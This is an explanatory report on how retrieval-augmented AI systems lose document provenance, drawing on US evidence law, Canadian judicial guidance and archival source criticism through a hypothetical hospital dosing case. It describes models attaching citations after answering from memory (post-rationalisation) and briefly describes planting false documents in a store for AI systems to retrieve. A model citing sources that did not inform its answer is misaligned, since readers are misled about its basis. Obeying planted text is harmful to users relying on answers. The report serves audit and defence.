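# How AI systems that answer from retrieved documents should express doubt about their sources, and how auditors can check

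## From a stored document to a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches passages from a document store or the web, and a language model uses them to write an answer to a question, usually with citations. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not learn in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

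Citations are a large part of retrieval's appeal. Without retrieval, a model answers from its *parametric memory*, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document, and nobody can look that up. A cited answer seems to come with its *provenance*, the history of who made a document or claim and when, who passed it on, and how it changed before reaching the reader. How much of that history survives depends on a chain of software steps, most of which engineers built to find relevant text rather than to preserve its history.

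In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist asks a hospital's RAG system what daily limit the hospital's protocol sets for a drug. The system retrieves a scan of the protocol with the signature page missing, a staff newsletter, and an AI-written summary of the newsletter. All three give 40 mg. The system answers "40 mg per day" and cites all three, so the answer looks well confirmed. But the summary adds nothing to the newsletter, the newsletter probably took its number from the protocol, and nobody has confirmed that the scanned protocol is the current one.

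### What each step can lose

First, a clerk uploads a file to the document store, or a program copies in a shared drive. The author, date and version can be lost at this step, since the file name is often the only label that comes with the document. False material enters the same way. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe how an insider, a customer using a ticket system or an attacker with access to a shared drive could plant a document worded to match likely questions.

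A disorganized index can cause errors without any attacker. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) imagine a purchasing agent that approves a vendor under an archived risk policy because the old and current policies sat in the same index and nothing marked which was in force. The pharmacist's scan could likewise be last year's protocol. Its last page may be missing simply because a sheet feeder skipped it, or the document may be a draft that nobody signed.

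A scanned page is a picture, so software must turn it into text. Engineers call this optical character recognition (OCR) or, when the software also recovers tables and layout, document parsing. Errors are still common. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a real capture such as a phone photograph of a printout. The best model averaged 79.69 points out of 100, and models scored 11.61 points lower on average on real captures than on clean pages. The score combines text with formulas and tables, so it does not mean that a fifth of the words are wrong. Plain prose should do better, but a dosing protocol may well list its limits in a table. On one clean page in the test, a parser dropped one label and its 25% weight while keeping the neighbouring labels, an omission that would be hard to spot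 without the original.

Averages also hide the errors that matter most. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParseBench-2* that one wrong digit barely changes the usual similarity score of a long page, though it can become a wrong fact in a generated answer. They show a page on which one commercial parser invented a whole table of percentages. The metric from their benchmark's first edition gave that output 98.6 out of 100, the same score it gave a rival parser that had the page right. LlamaIndex, where the researchers work, makes the rival parser. That is a reason to be cautious about their ranking of parsers, but it hardly weakens their point about the metric.

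Even a transcription with every character right can mislead. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) describe a contract in which the deadline "ninety (90)" is struck out and replaced with sixty days. The OCR software dropped the strikethrough, producing "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the model's answer attributed the conflict to "drafting errors" in the contract. On documents whose visual styling carries meaning, they measured 82.9% accuracy for the OCR but only 52.8% for the answers based on it. If a member of the hospital's drug committee had crossed out 40 and written 20 beside it, the pharmacist's system could have received both numbers with no sign of which one applied.

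The system then cuts the text into passages, or chunks, because search needs units of a workable size. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, which severs content "mid-thought", in the words of Tang and colleagues. Each passage is separated from the text around it. A passage reading "maximum 40 mg daily" looks complete without the heading that limits the dose to certain patients, the footnote about kidney disease, or the word DRAFT on page one.

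Authorship and date go the same way unless the designer prevents it, and preventing it is not hard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata, that is, as labels stored with the text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system over 265 articles and books that puts title, author and year at the head of every chunk. So this particular loss is a design choice. (A label copied from a false title page is of course still false.)

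The system then builds an index, which makes the passages searchable. A sparse index matches exact words, while a dense index turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Many systems keep both. Some also index text written by a model. RAPTOR, which Tang and colleagues treat as the standard example, groups passages, has a model summarise each group, and then summarises the summaries. A search can return one of these summaries instead of an original passage. The summary loses the exact wording of the originals and may blend several authors.

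When a question arrives, the system ranks passages by how well they match it, not by their authority, so a newsletter that uses the pharmacist's phrasing can outrank the protocol. Sulpovar and colleagues note that the basic RAG design has no mechanism for tracking authorship, enforcing versions or detecting changes to a document after it entered the store, though operators can add all of these. Running the search again may not show which documents the system originally retrieved. In their test on 1,060 synthetic documents, a dense index with realistic production settings returned varying sets of documents for 80% of 50 queries when each was repeated. They are promoting their own remedy, and ordinary word-matching search was perfectly stable in the same test, so the figure describes one configuration and not retrieval in general.

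In newer, *agentic* RAG systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop, so an investigator has no fixed sequence of steps to inspect afterwards. Some newer pipelines also generate part of their own evidence. MedRGAG, a medical question-answering system that Tang and colleagues cover, generates background documents to fill gaps in what it retrieved, then selects its final evidence from both the retrieved and the generated documents. The AI-written summary in the pharmacist's case is a milder example, since it was at least based on a newsletter.

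The selected passages go into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Many systems first prune the passages or compress them into summaries, and either step can remove a qualification. The designer again decides whether to include the source's name and date. Their effect can be hard to see from outside. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that adding source information to the prompt helped raise models' scores on one set of questions, although the models did not explicitly use it.

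The model then writes its answer, but nothing forces it to use the retrieved passages. Darapaneni and colleagues separate two ways an answer can go wrong. Either the relevant clause never reached the prompt, or it did and the model contradicted it. The first is a search problem and the second a model problem, so they need different repairs. A correct answer may not come from the passages either. If 40 mg is also the limit in published drug references, the model could produce the figure from parametric memory without using the scan.

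That possibility is why citations need two terms. A *supported citation* points to a passage that states or implies the claim. A *faithful citation* is a supported citation to a passage that also influenced the model in making the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction, using "correct" for what this report calls "supported". In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its parametric memory and then attach a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the passage. Post-rationalisation is visible in the output only when it is done badly, such as when the attached passage is about Berlin's night-life.

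Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that a supported but unfaithful citation sends the reader to "evidence lacking confirmatory power", which seems a little strong. A pharmacist who opens the signed, current protocol and finds 40 mg there has an answer, wherever the model got the number. The citation harms readers who don't open the document and assume the answer came from it. It also harms readers who would have wanted to see a conflicting passage, because a model looking for supporting passages has no reason to cite one.

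### Authentic, unaltered, reliable

The losses along the way damage different qualities of a source, which people confuse in everyday speech. A document has *authenticity* if it is what it purports to be, and *integrity* if it has not changed since a stated moment. A source's *reliability* is how far one can trust it to state facts correctly, given who made it and how.

Archivists define authenticity in slightly different ways. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary includes freedom from tampering in its definition. The archival scholar Heather MacNeil, in *Providing Grounds for Trust*, splits authenticity into identity (did the purported author write the document?) and integrity (has anyone altered it since?). Treating integrity separately is useful for digital files, because a forged file can remain unchanged from the day it was uploaded. Conversely, OCR software can get a digit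 wrong when it extracts text from a genuine paper protocol, even if the protocol itself was never altered.

Definitions of reliability differ. In the study of documentary form, according to the Society of American Archivists' entry *reliability*, a record is reliable if a competent authority created it by an established process and it is complete in all its formal elements. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* requires the content to be a full and accurate representation of the facts. A retrieval system can rarely compare a document's content with the facts, but it can sometimes establish who made the document and how, so in practice it has to judge reliability mostly on that basis.

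The missing signature page therefore weakens the case for the record's authenticity. The Society of American Archivists treats the presence of a signature as a fundamental test of authenticity, and MacNeil places a traditional record's marks of validation at its foot, which the scan lacks. The missing page also leaves the record incomplete in form, which counts against its reliability. Still, a missing signature does not show that the document was forged, and courts and archives have other ways to establish what a document is.

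### Doubt about the source and doubt about the claim

*Source doubt* is doubt about where a statement came from, and *claim doubt* is doubt about whether it is true. Two more invented documents show the difference. Suppose a member of staff forges a memo from the chief pharmacist that correctly gives the protocol's limit as 40 mg. Now suppose the protocol's limit is 20 mg, and the hospital's authentic newsletter, printed and stored without alteration, wrongly gives it as 40 mg because an editor misread a table.

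The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, quoted by the Society of American Archivists, distinguishes two kinds of authenticity. A document is diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its time and place and carries the signatures of the people competent to issue it. It is historically authentic if what it attests is true. This distinction covers both the genuine newsletter that was wrong and the forged memo that was right.

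The pharmacist asked what the protocol sets, so source doubt and claim doubt overlap more than usual. If the scan is the protocol in force, complete and correctly transcribed, then 40 mg is the right answer, so almost all the doubt is about the source. If the pharmacist had asked whether 40 mg is a safe dose, even an authentic protocol could be wrong. The same three documents would then leave a good deal of claim doubt, and a phone call to check the signature would not reduce it.

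If the system answers only "40 mg" with three citations, the pharmacist won't learn about the missing page or the figure's likely common origin. A standing warning that sources may contain errors wouldn't help, because it would apply equally to every answer. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), the abstract of a project on tools for intelligence analysts, finds that current RAG systems often lack the means to assess uncertainty in their sources rigorously or to communicate it openly.

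An outsider also needs a way to check what the system tells the pharmacist. If the answer added that the scan lacks its signature page, that sentence would be model output like the rest and could be false. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the logs a platform can keep of which documents the system retrieved, what content it passed to the model, and which citations the model produced. Such logs are not tamper-evident, so someone could alter them without leaving a trace. None of the four major vendors in that survey, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, offers cryptographic proof of where its stored documents came from, and the citations remain the model's own attributions. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) adds that a system may cite evidence nobody can later reconstruct. A hospital inspector who arrives six months later would need to know which scan was stored on the day of the pharmacist's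 question, what text the software had extracted from it, which passages reached the prompt, and whether the answer would have been different without them.

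## How courts decide whether an item is what it is said to be

Suppose one of the hospital's patients takes too much of the drug and sues, and the patient's lawyer offers the scanned protocol as an exhibit. In a US federal court, the judge would first decide whether the scan is *admissible*, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury would then decide its *weight*, meaning how much it proves. Most of the law on authenticity concerns the judge's decision. The standard for admission is lower than many people expect, largely because the jury can still decide that the exhibit proves little.

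### A low bar and a higher one

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that under this standard the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not, so the judge need not believe the claim.

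The standard comes from Rule 104(b), which covers evidence whose relevance depends on some other fact. The scan is evidence of the hospital's rules only if it is a copy of them, so its relevance depends on its authenticity. Rule 104(a) covers most other preliminary questions, such as whether a witness qualifies as an expert, and requires the judge to personally find the fact by a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means more likely than not. Suppose a judge puts the chance that the scan is genuine at 40%, but thinks a reasonable juror could put it at 60%. The scan would pass under Rule 104(b) and fail under Rule 104(a).

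Courts have confused the two tests. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes courts that applied the weaker test where they should have applied the stronger one. One cause is that the text of Rule 104(a) omits the preponderance standard, which the Supreme Court supplied in a 1987 case. In May 2026 the committee voted to seek public comment on adding the standard to the rule.

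Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of proof that can meet this low standard, and proponents may use other kinds. A witness with knowledge can identify the item, so the secretary of the hospital's drug committee could testify that this is the protocol. Someone who knows a person's handwriting can recognise a signature. An item's own contents can be enough if they fit the circumstances, as when a letter contains facts that only its supposed author knew. A document at least 20 years old qualifies if its condition raises no suspicion and it was found where a genuine one would probably be.

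Rule 901(b)(9) is the example closest to software. It lets a proponent authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it gives accurate results. Few litigants seem to use it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this rule. The proponent had relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen of the 19 also mentioned a witness with knowledge, which is usually an easier way to authenticate an item.

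The word "accurate" causes the difficulty, because accuracy is a matter of reliability, while the other nine examples concern whether an item is genuine. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants the rule repealed for roughly this reason. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, agrees that the rule confuses genuineness with reliability but advised against considering repeal for now, because evidence from simple machines such as electric scales may depend on it. The essay shows that this confusion affects court rulings. In a dispute over a roof, a federal court in Louisiana relied on an earlier appeals opinion under which a party offering Google Earth images would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". That is much harder than showing that the images came from Google Earth.

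Rule 902 lets some items in without a live witness. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a record came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file, usually by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash, a short code computed from a file. Neither certificate proves that the contents are true. The official note to Rule 902(13) gives the example of a defamation case in which the plaintiff offers a certificate describing how a web page was retrieved. Even if the certificate authenticates the page, the defendant can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Similarly, a RAG system that saves an exact copy of a web page can show what the page contained at that moment but not who wrote it.

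### Chain of custody

Courts require more proof of identity for interchangeable items than for unique ones. In *United States v. Cardenas* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a unique, identifiable item that resists change needs only testimony that it is what the proponent claims. If an item is hard to identify and easy to alter, the proponent must show a chain of custody complete enough to make substitution, contamination or tampering improbable. For example, a witness can recognise a pistol by its serial number but can't recognise a particular gram of white powder. A laboratory's finding that a powder is cocaine matters only if the police took that same powder from the defendant, and the only way to show this is to account for everyone who held it in between.

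The proponent has to show only that interference is improbable and does not have to rule out every possibility. In *Gallego v. United States* (1960), an appeals court told judges to consider the nature of the article, how it was kept, and how likely it was that someone had interfered with it. In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), the court admitted seized marijuana even though one of the agents who had held it did not testify. It held that a missing link in the chain of custody does not bar an item if other proof sufficiently shows that the item is what it is said to be and that nobody materially altered it.

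In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court endorsed an earlier court's statement that gaps in custody normally affect the weight of evidence and not its admissibility. The jury hears about the gap and discounts the item as it sees fit. But in *Graham v. State* (1970), the Indiana Supreme Court reversed a drug conviction over an unexplained gap in the custody of a small quantity of powder, reasoning that the danger of tampering or mistake is greatest with small, interchangeable exhibits. So a gap can keep an item out when a swap would have been easy and nothing else ties the item to the case.

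A passage in a document store is more like the powder than the pistol. "Maximum 40 mg daily" looks the same whether it came from this year's protocol, last year's or a forgery, and examining it closely reveals very little about its source or whether someone has edited it. By the reasoning in *Cardenas*, digital text needs the fuller kind of custody record unless it has something like a hash to serve as a serial number.

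### Statements inside statements

Custody rules track objects as they pass between people, but statements are also passed on, and each person can get them wrong. *Hearsay* is a statement someone made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude it by default, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. They allow many exceptions for statements made in conditions that favour accuracy, such as routine business records. For hearsay within hearsay, Rule 805 requires each layer to satisfy its own exception.

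*Johnson v. Lutz*, decided by New York's highest court in 1930, predates the rule but shows why each layer needs separate treatment. A police officer wrote a report of a fatal collision based on what bystanders had said. The officer had a duty to make such reports, but the bystanders had no duty to provide information. Reliable police record-keeping therefore did not make the bystanders' account reliable, and the court excluded the report.

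The pharmacist's three documents likewise raise different hearsay questions. The protocol may not be hearsay at all, since the patient's lawyer offers it to show what the hospital told its staff to do, and an instruction is neither true nor false. The newsletter's sentence about the protocol, however, is an assertion by an editor, who may have misread a table. The AI-written summary adds another layer, for which the hearsay rule is poorly suited. As Furman explains, the rule probably does not cover AI output, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

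The committee would instead test machine output roughly as courts test expert witnesses. It published a first version of a new Rule 707 for this purpose in August 2025, and the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline were mixed. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted revisions, and 27 opposed it. The version revised in May 2026 applies when a party offers the product of an AI system without an expert, and the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. The proponent must show four things:

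- the evidence will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury;
- it has an adequate basis in facts or data;
- the method behind it is reliable;
- the system applied that method reliably to the case at hand.

Meeting these conditions would normally take an expert. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note also suggests that the judge ask what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. An auditor of a RAG system would want to ask the same questions. According to the note, a Rule 902(13) certificate would not be enough, because it covers authenticity but not reliability.

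If the rule applied to the pharmacist's AI-written summary, a successful showing would establish only that the program summarises well, not that the newsletter is correct. Rule 805 is useful for retrieval systems because it considers each layer separately. An accurate summary of a mistaken newsletter is still mistaken, and testing the program won't reveal that.

### When someone says the item is a fake

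Generative AI makes Rule 901's low standard look riskier, because an honest witness can recognise people in a video that a computer made. Capra told the committee that under current law such a witness would be enough to send the video to the jury, even after a credible challenge. A federal court in Virginia ruled in much the same way. A New York appeals court instead excluded a video as a deepfake, over a dissenting objection that the majority was making every party prove that the evidence it offers is not fake.

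The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would change both results. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, would first have to present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. The proponent ordinarily meets the same low standard under Rule 901(a), but a bare accusation does not satisfy it. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the people in the video would not ordinarily be enough at that point. The draft covers items offered under Rule 902 as well as Rule 901, and the challenger would normally have to give notice before trial.

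The first step depends on what counts as a ground for suspicion. Capra proposed a list of grounds in a September 2026 memo, and *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises it. The list includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper, and the absence of the original file when a party offers a derivative. It also includes the proponent's known use of generative AI and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa, a business commentator, points out that at most two of the eight entries describe anything a person could see or hear in the item, while the others concern its history and surroundings.

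Elizabeth Shapiro of the US Justice Department raised what seems to me the hardest objection to draft

One objection to Rule 901(c) is that it would require a challenger to make the first showing that an item is fake, which may be impossible if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances can reveal a fake, such as the device it came from, but that helps only when somebody looks into them. Brinsa recounts a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person based on it. The docket shows no ruling on authenticity. Nobody has established that AI was involved, but the case suggests that a fabrication can lead to an indictment when no one has a specific reason to question it.

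It is hard to judge how often deepfakes are offered as evidence. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed trial judges, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had handled a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Some committee members took this as a reason to wait, adding that courts have always dealt with forgeries. But the survey counted only challenges, so it left out any fake that nobody noticed. Of the judges who had not handled such a claim, 82% said they would want some initial showing before hearing one, so the first step of the draft mostly describes what judges would do anyway.

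The initial showing also guards against rejecting genuine evidence. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a party can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Commentators call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. Existing rules give courts some protection against it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court agreed, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

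Neither draft is close to becoming law, so courts still apply the ordinary Rule 901 to suspected deepfakes. In May 2026 the committee decided against publishing the revised Rule 707 and kept Rule 901(c) in reserve, so that technical experts and litigators could discuss both in the autumn. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The committee's decision on the drafts is less clear. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI.

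### The Canadian guidance

Canada has taken a quicker route by giving judges non-binding advice on how to use existing law. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, released guidance on digital media evidence on October 20, 2026. According to the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the Council tells judges to assess authentication, reliability and weight separately, since an authentic recording can still deserve little weight.

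The guidance treats challenges much as draft Rule 901(c) does. A party who calls a video fake needs some support, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a possible motive for fabricating it. One case it cites is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

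The guidance also notes that logs and metadata can help show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but can't show that the content was real to begin with. It tells judges to ask who vouches for an item, and to notice careful phrases such as "I received this video from another person". A witness who can honestly say only that has shown that they had the file, but not where it came from. Most RAG systems can likewise report only that a file was in the store under a certain name, yet a citation that reads "Hospital Protocol, page 3" implies that the file really is the hospital's protocol.

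### What a retrieval system can borrow

A RAG system makes a decision like the judge's each time it admits a passage to the prompt, and the reader makes one like the jury's when relying on the answer. The system should apply a low standard of proof, because requiring full proof of authenticity would exclude the pharmacist's scan, which is probably the best evidence in the store. There should still be some evidence that the scan is the protocol, such as an upload record from the pharmacy department. A file name alone is weak evidence, since anyone can type one.

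Specific grounds for doubt, such as the missing signature page, should then raise the standard of proof, as they would under draft Rule 901(c). The system should look for positive proof, perhaps an entry in the hospital's register of current documents. If it finds none, it should tell the pharmacist that it could not confirm the scan is the protocol in force, and give the missing page as the reason. A standing warning on every answer would resemble the demonstration in *Peterson* and give an excuse to readers who would prefer to ignore a genuine document.

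A designer would need to adjust Capra's list before using it. Missing metadata can be suspicious in a lawsuit because original recordings usually have it, but in a RAG system a missing date is not evidence of forgery unless the designer preserved dates. Shapiro's objection also applies to RAG systems, because a skilled forger will leave no grounds for suspicion. When a patient's safety depends on a document, it would be wiser to check its origin every time, even if nothing looks wrong.

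The trouble with Rule 901(b)(9) is a reason not to give each source a single trust score. The hospital's genuine newsletter with the wrong limit and the forged memo with the right one might both score 50 out of 100, yet the pharmacist should look up the protocol in the first case and report a forgery in the second. Separate statements about authenticity and reliability would let the pharmacist tell which to do.

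### Where the comparison fails

Rule 901's low bar is tolerable in court because the opposing party can still challenge an item after it is admitted. The hospital's lawyers can cross-examine whoever produced the scan, call an expert and argue to the jury that the missing page matters. Under draft Rule 901(c), they could still dispute an item before the jury after it had satisfied the judge. The pharmacist has nobody to challenge the document for them and may not know that a page is missing. An AI system that used the courts' low bar without a substitute for the opposing party would let in doubtful documents that nobody would question.

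Burdens of proof run into the same problem. Draft Rule 901(c) assigns the first step to one party and the second to another, but a RAG system would have to raise the challenge, answer it and rule on it. It is hardly neutral either, since a model that already has an answer and searches for a passage to support it acts like a proponent. Courts can also punish dishonesty. One committee member noted that offering a deepfake as evidence is a crime, which deters people. By contrast, someone who plants a false page on the web for an AI system to find may never learn who read it, let alone face them in court.

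The courts' thresholds don't transfer well to AI systems. "More likely than not" is the standard for letting a jury consider an item, and in a criminal trial the jury must still be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The pharmacist has no such later stage. A 51% chance that the scan is the current protocol might justify showing it to the pharmacist, but it would be a poor basis for a dose.

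Some hearings are closer to the pharmacist's situation. In US Social Security cases, an administrative law judge decides whether a person qualifies for benefits, usually with no lawyer arguing for the government. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), a plurality of the Supreme Court described these proceedings as inquisitorial, with the judge responsible for investigating the facts and developing the arguments on both sides. These judges also encounter forged documents. A Justice Department official told the evidence committee that applicants may create fake reports with AI or just a word processor, and the department has been preparing a survey of these judges to find out what they need.

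A retrieval system could have a similar duty. Before answering "40 mg", it would search for a newer protocol, a notice changing the limit, or any document that gives a different figure, and it would tell the pharmacist what it found. The administrative law judge must also give written reasons for a decision so that a court can review it if the applicant appeals. A pharmacist who later questions the system's answer would need a comparable record of what the system searched for, found and left out.

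## How archivists and historians test a document

A historian reading an old document has no opposing lawyer to challenge it either, and can rarely question the author. Historians and archivists have written down how they challenge documents on their own, and some of their tests suit the pharmacist's three documents better than the courts' rules do.

### Keeping records together

Archivists use provenance to mean a principle for organizing records as well as a record's history. French and Dutch archivists developed this principle in the nineteenth century. An archive keeps each creator's records together, separate from everyone else's, and in the creator's original order. Libraries can shelve books by subject because authors usually write a book to stand alone, but a record is a by-product of someone's work, and much of its meaning comes from the records around it.

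Suppose the hospital's drug committee has a folder containing the agenda and minutes of its March meeting, the protocol, and the circular that sent it to the wards. If the protocol's signature page were missing, an archivist would still have little doubt about what the document was, because the minutes record its approval and the circular gives its starting date.

A RAG system can lose this context at two points. Uploading the protocol alone separates it from its folder, and splitting it into passages separates each passage from the rest of the document. A dense index then places "maximum 40 mg daily" near text of similar meaning, such as the newsletter, which amounts to filing by subject. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1898), a classic French manual of historical method, describes how collectors of Latin inscriptions, some of whom had grouped them by subject,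 took two centuries to agree on grouping them by place. It quotes a critic who compared grouping by subject to cutting up Cicero's speeches, treatises and letters and sorting the fragments by topic.

The manual advises compilers to arrange documents by date, place or alphabet, and to add whatever subject indexes readers need. This would work for software too, since a dense index does little harm if the store also records which folder each passage came from and what was next to it. Putting a title and date at the head of each chunk partly restores its link to the document, but not to the folder. *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* (Colavizza and Jaillant, 2026), published by the professional association for the UK and Ireland, advises archives to leave original files and folder structures alone and make separate copies for AI, each linked to its original.

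This assumes the records had an order worth keeping. Duranti (1995), in *Reliability and Authenticity*, complained that office computers had produced "the sloppiest records creation ever", with too many duplicates and too many people involved in each transaction. A hospital's shared drive may well fit that description, and keeping its folders as they are would then only preserve the disorder.

### The form of a document and the procedure behind it

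Diplomatics is the study of how documents are created, what form they take, how they reach later readers, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts they record. Duranti's *Diplomatics* (1989) traces the field to a problem with forgeries. In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic because it was kept in a temple, public office or archive, so people began depositing forgeries there. A document store has the same weakness if users assume that anything in it is the hospital's own record.

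The discipline took shape in a dispute over old charters. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published rules for testing old parchments and used them to reject a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I. This cast doubt on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which belonged to a Benedictine monastery. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with a treatise that examined the ink, script, language, set phrases, signatures and seals of about 200 documents. With enough examples, a scholar can compare a doubtful charter with what its supposed issuer normally produced.

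Software could do the same for the pharmacist's scan. If every other protocol in the hospital has a reference number, an approval date and a review date, a program can check whether this one does too. A mismatch would be more informative than a match, since a forger can copy the template.

Duranti describes legal authenticity as well as the diplomatic and historical kinds. A document is legally authentic when a public authority has vouched for it. A document can have any one of the three kinds without the others. For example, medieval owners sometimes replaced charters lost to fire or war with new ones that had the same contents. The seals were counterfeit and the wording was slightly wrong for the supposed date, but the rights described were real.

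In her 1995 article, Duranti argues that only a complete form and a controlled creation procedure make a record reliable. The form usually must include a date and a signature. She compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager emails straight to an employee. Both are originals, but a reader can act on the first and should verify the second. By this test, a protocol that a committee reviewed and signed is more reliable than a newsletter that one editor wrote, however careful the editor was.

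Nobody can therefore make a record more reliable after its creation. Duranti gives the example of an electronic message created without a fixed form or a controlled procedure. Sealing or time-stamping the message can make it authentic, but not more reliable. In the terminology database of InterPARES Trust, an international research project on trustworthy digital records, reliability is likewise the sole responsibility of the record's creator. By the same reasoning, hashing the pharmacist's scan would not make an unsigned draft more reliable.

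Copies differ in reliability too. Duranti uses the term *simple copy* for a transcription that ignores the original's form and that the copyist has neither dated nor attested, and rates such copies highly unreliable. Text from OCR software usually fits that description. But when officials in Roman towns copied private agreements into public registers, the public procedure made the copies more reliable than the originals. A hospital could similarly make its extracted text more reliable by having a named pharmacist check it against the scan and date the check.

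Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, lists accuracy as a separate quality from reliability and authenticity. This distinction helps when a parser turns 20 into 40 in a protocol, because the copy is inaccurate even though the protocol's authors and procedure are as sound as before. Duranti also recommends keeping *paradata*, information about the tools, procedures and people that processed a record, such as model versions and logs. She notes that existing frameworks don't treat an AI system as an author responsible for its actions. Paradata could show how the pharmacist's AI-written summary was produced, but the summary would have no responsible author until somebody at the hospital adopted it.

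### Where a document comes from

Historians call their tests *source criticism*. The classic manuals are by Ernst Bernheim (1889, in German) and by Langlois and Seignobos. In *external criticism*, historians ask who made a document, when and where, and what the maker copied it from. In *internal criticism*, they ask what the author meant and was in a position to know.

Langlois and Seignobos treat a name on a document as only a presumption about who wrote it. They describe how the forger Vrain-Lucas offered a Monsieur Chasles signed letters from Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, which Chasles believed were real. To test a name, the historian compares the document's handwriting, language and set phrases with those of its supposed time and place. The contents can also help date a document. It must be later than the last event it mentions, and it is probably earlier than the first event its author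 would have mentioned but didn't. If the pharmacist's scan refers to a ward that opened in May but omits a rule that the committee adopted in September, it probably dates from between May and September.

The historian then looks for mentions of the document in other sources. The manual describes a supposedly early medieval charter that nobody quoted before the seventeenth century, and that only a scholar convicted of fraud had ever seen. The absence of earlier quotations suggests a forgery. A system should likewise treat a hospital protocol as suspect if no minutes, circular or training slide mentions it, provided that the store contains the kinds of documents that would.

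### Three witnesses that are really one

In external criticism, historians also check whether documents that agree are independent. Langlois and Seignobos imagine twenty copies of a lost text, eighteen with reading A and two with reading B. If scribes copied seventeen of the eighteen from the remaining one, A has only one independent witness, so the historian can't choose it by majority and must compare the two readings on their merits.

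Shared mistakes reveal the copying, because independent witnesses are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. In the manual's phrase, "identity of errors attests community of origin." Agreement on a correct statement is little evidence of a common source, since independent witnesses who are right will also agree. With enough shared errors, an editor can draw a family tree of the copies, called a *stemma*.

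In the pharmacist's case, the number 40 is too simple to show which document was copied from which, but the text around it might. Suppose the protocol refers readers to section 7 instead of section 6. The newsletter repeats that mistake and also gives the protocol's starting date as 2 March, though the date in the protocol is 1 March, and the AI-written summary contains both mistakes. The wrong section number connects all three documents, and the wrong date suggests that the summary came from the newsletter. The system should then count one independent source for 40 mg, not three.

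The tree may still be missing a document. The newsletter's editor could have used an earlier draft of the protocol with the same wrong section number, which would matter if the committee changed the dose between that draft and the final version. The manual warns that the relationships among three or more documents can become tangled, for example when a later writer combined two earlier ones. A model that summarised the newsletter with the protocol also in its prompt would create the same problem.

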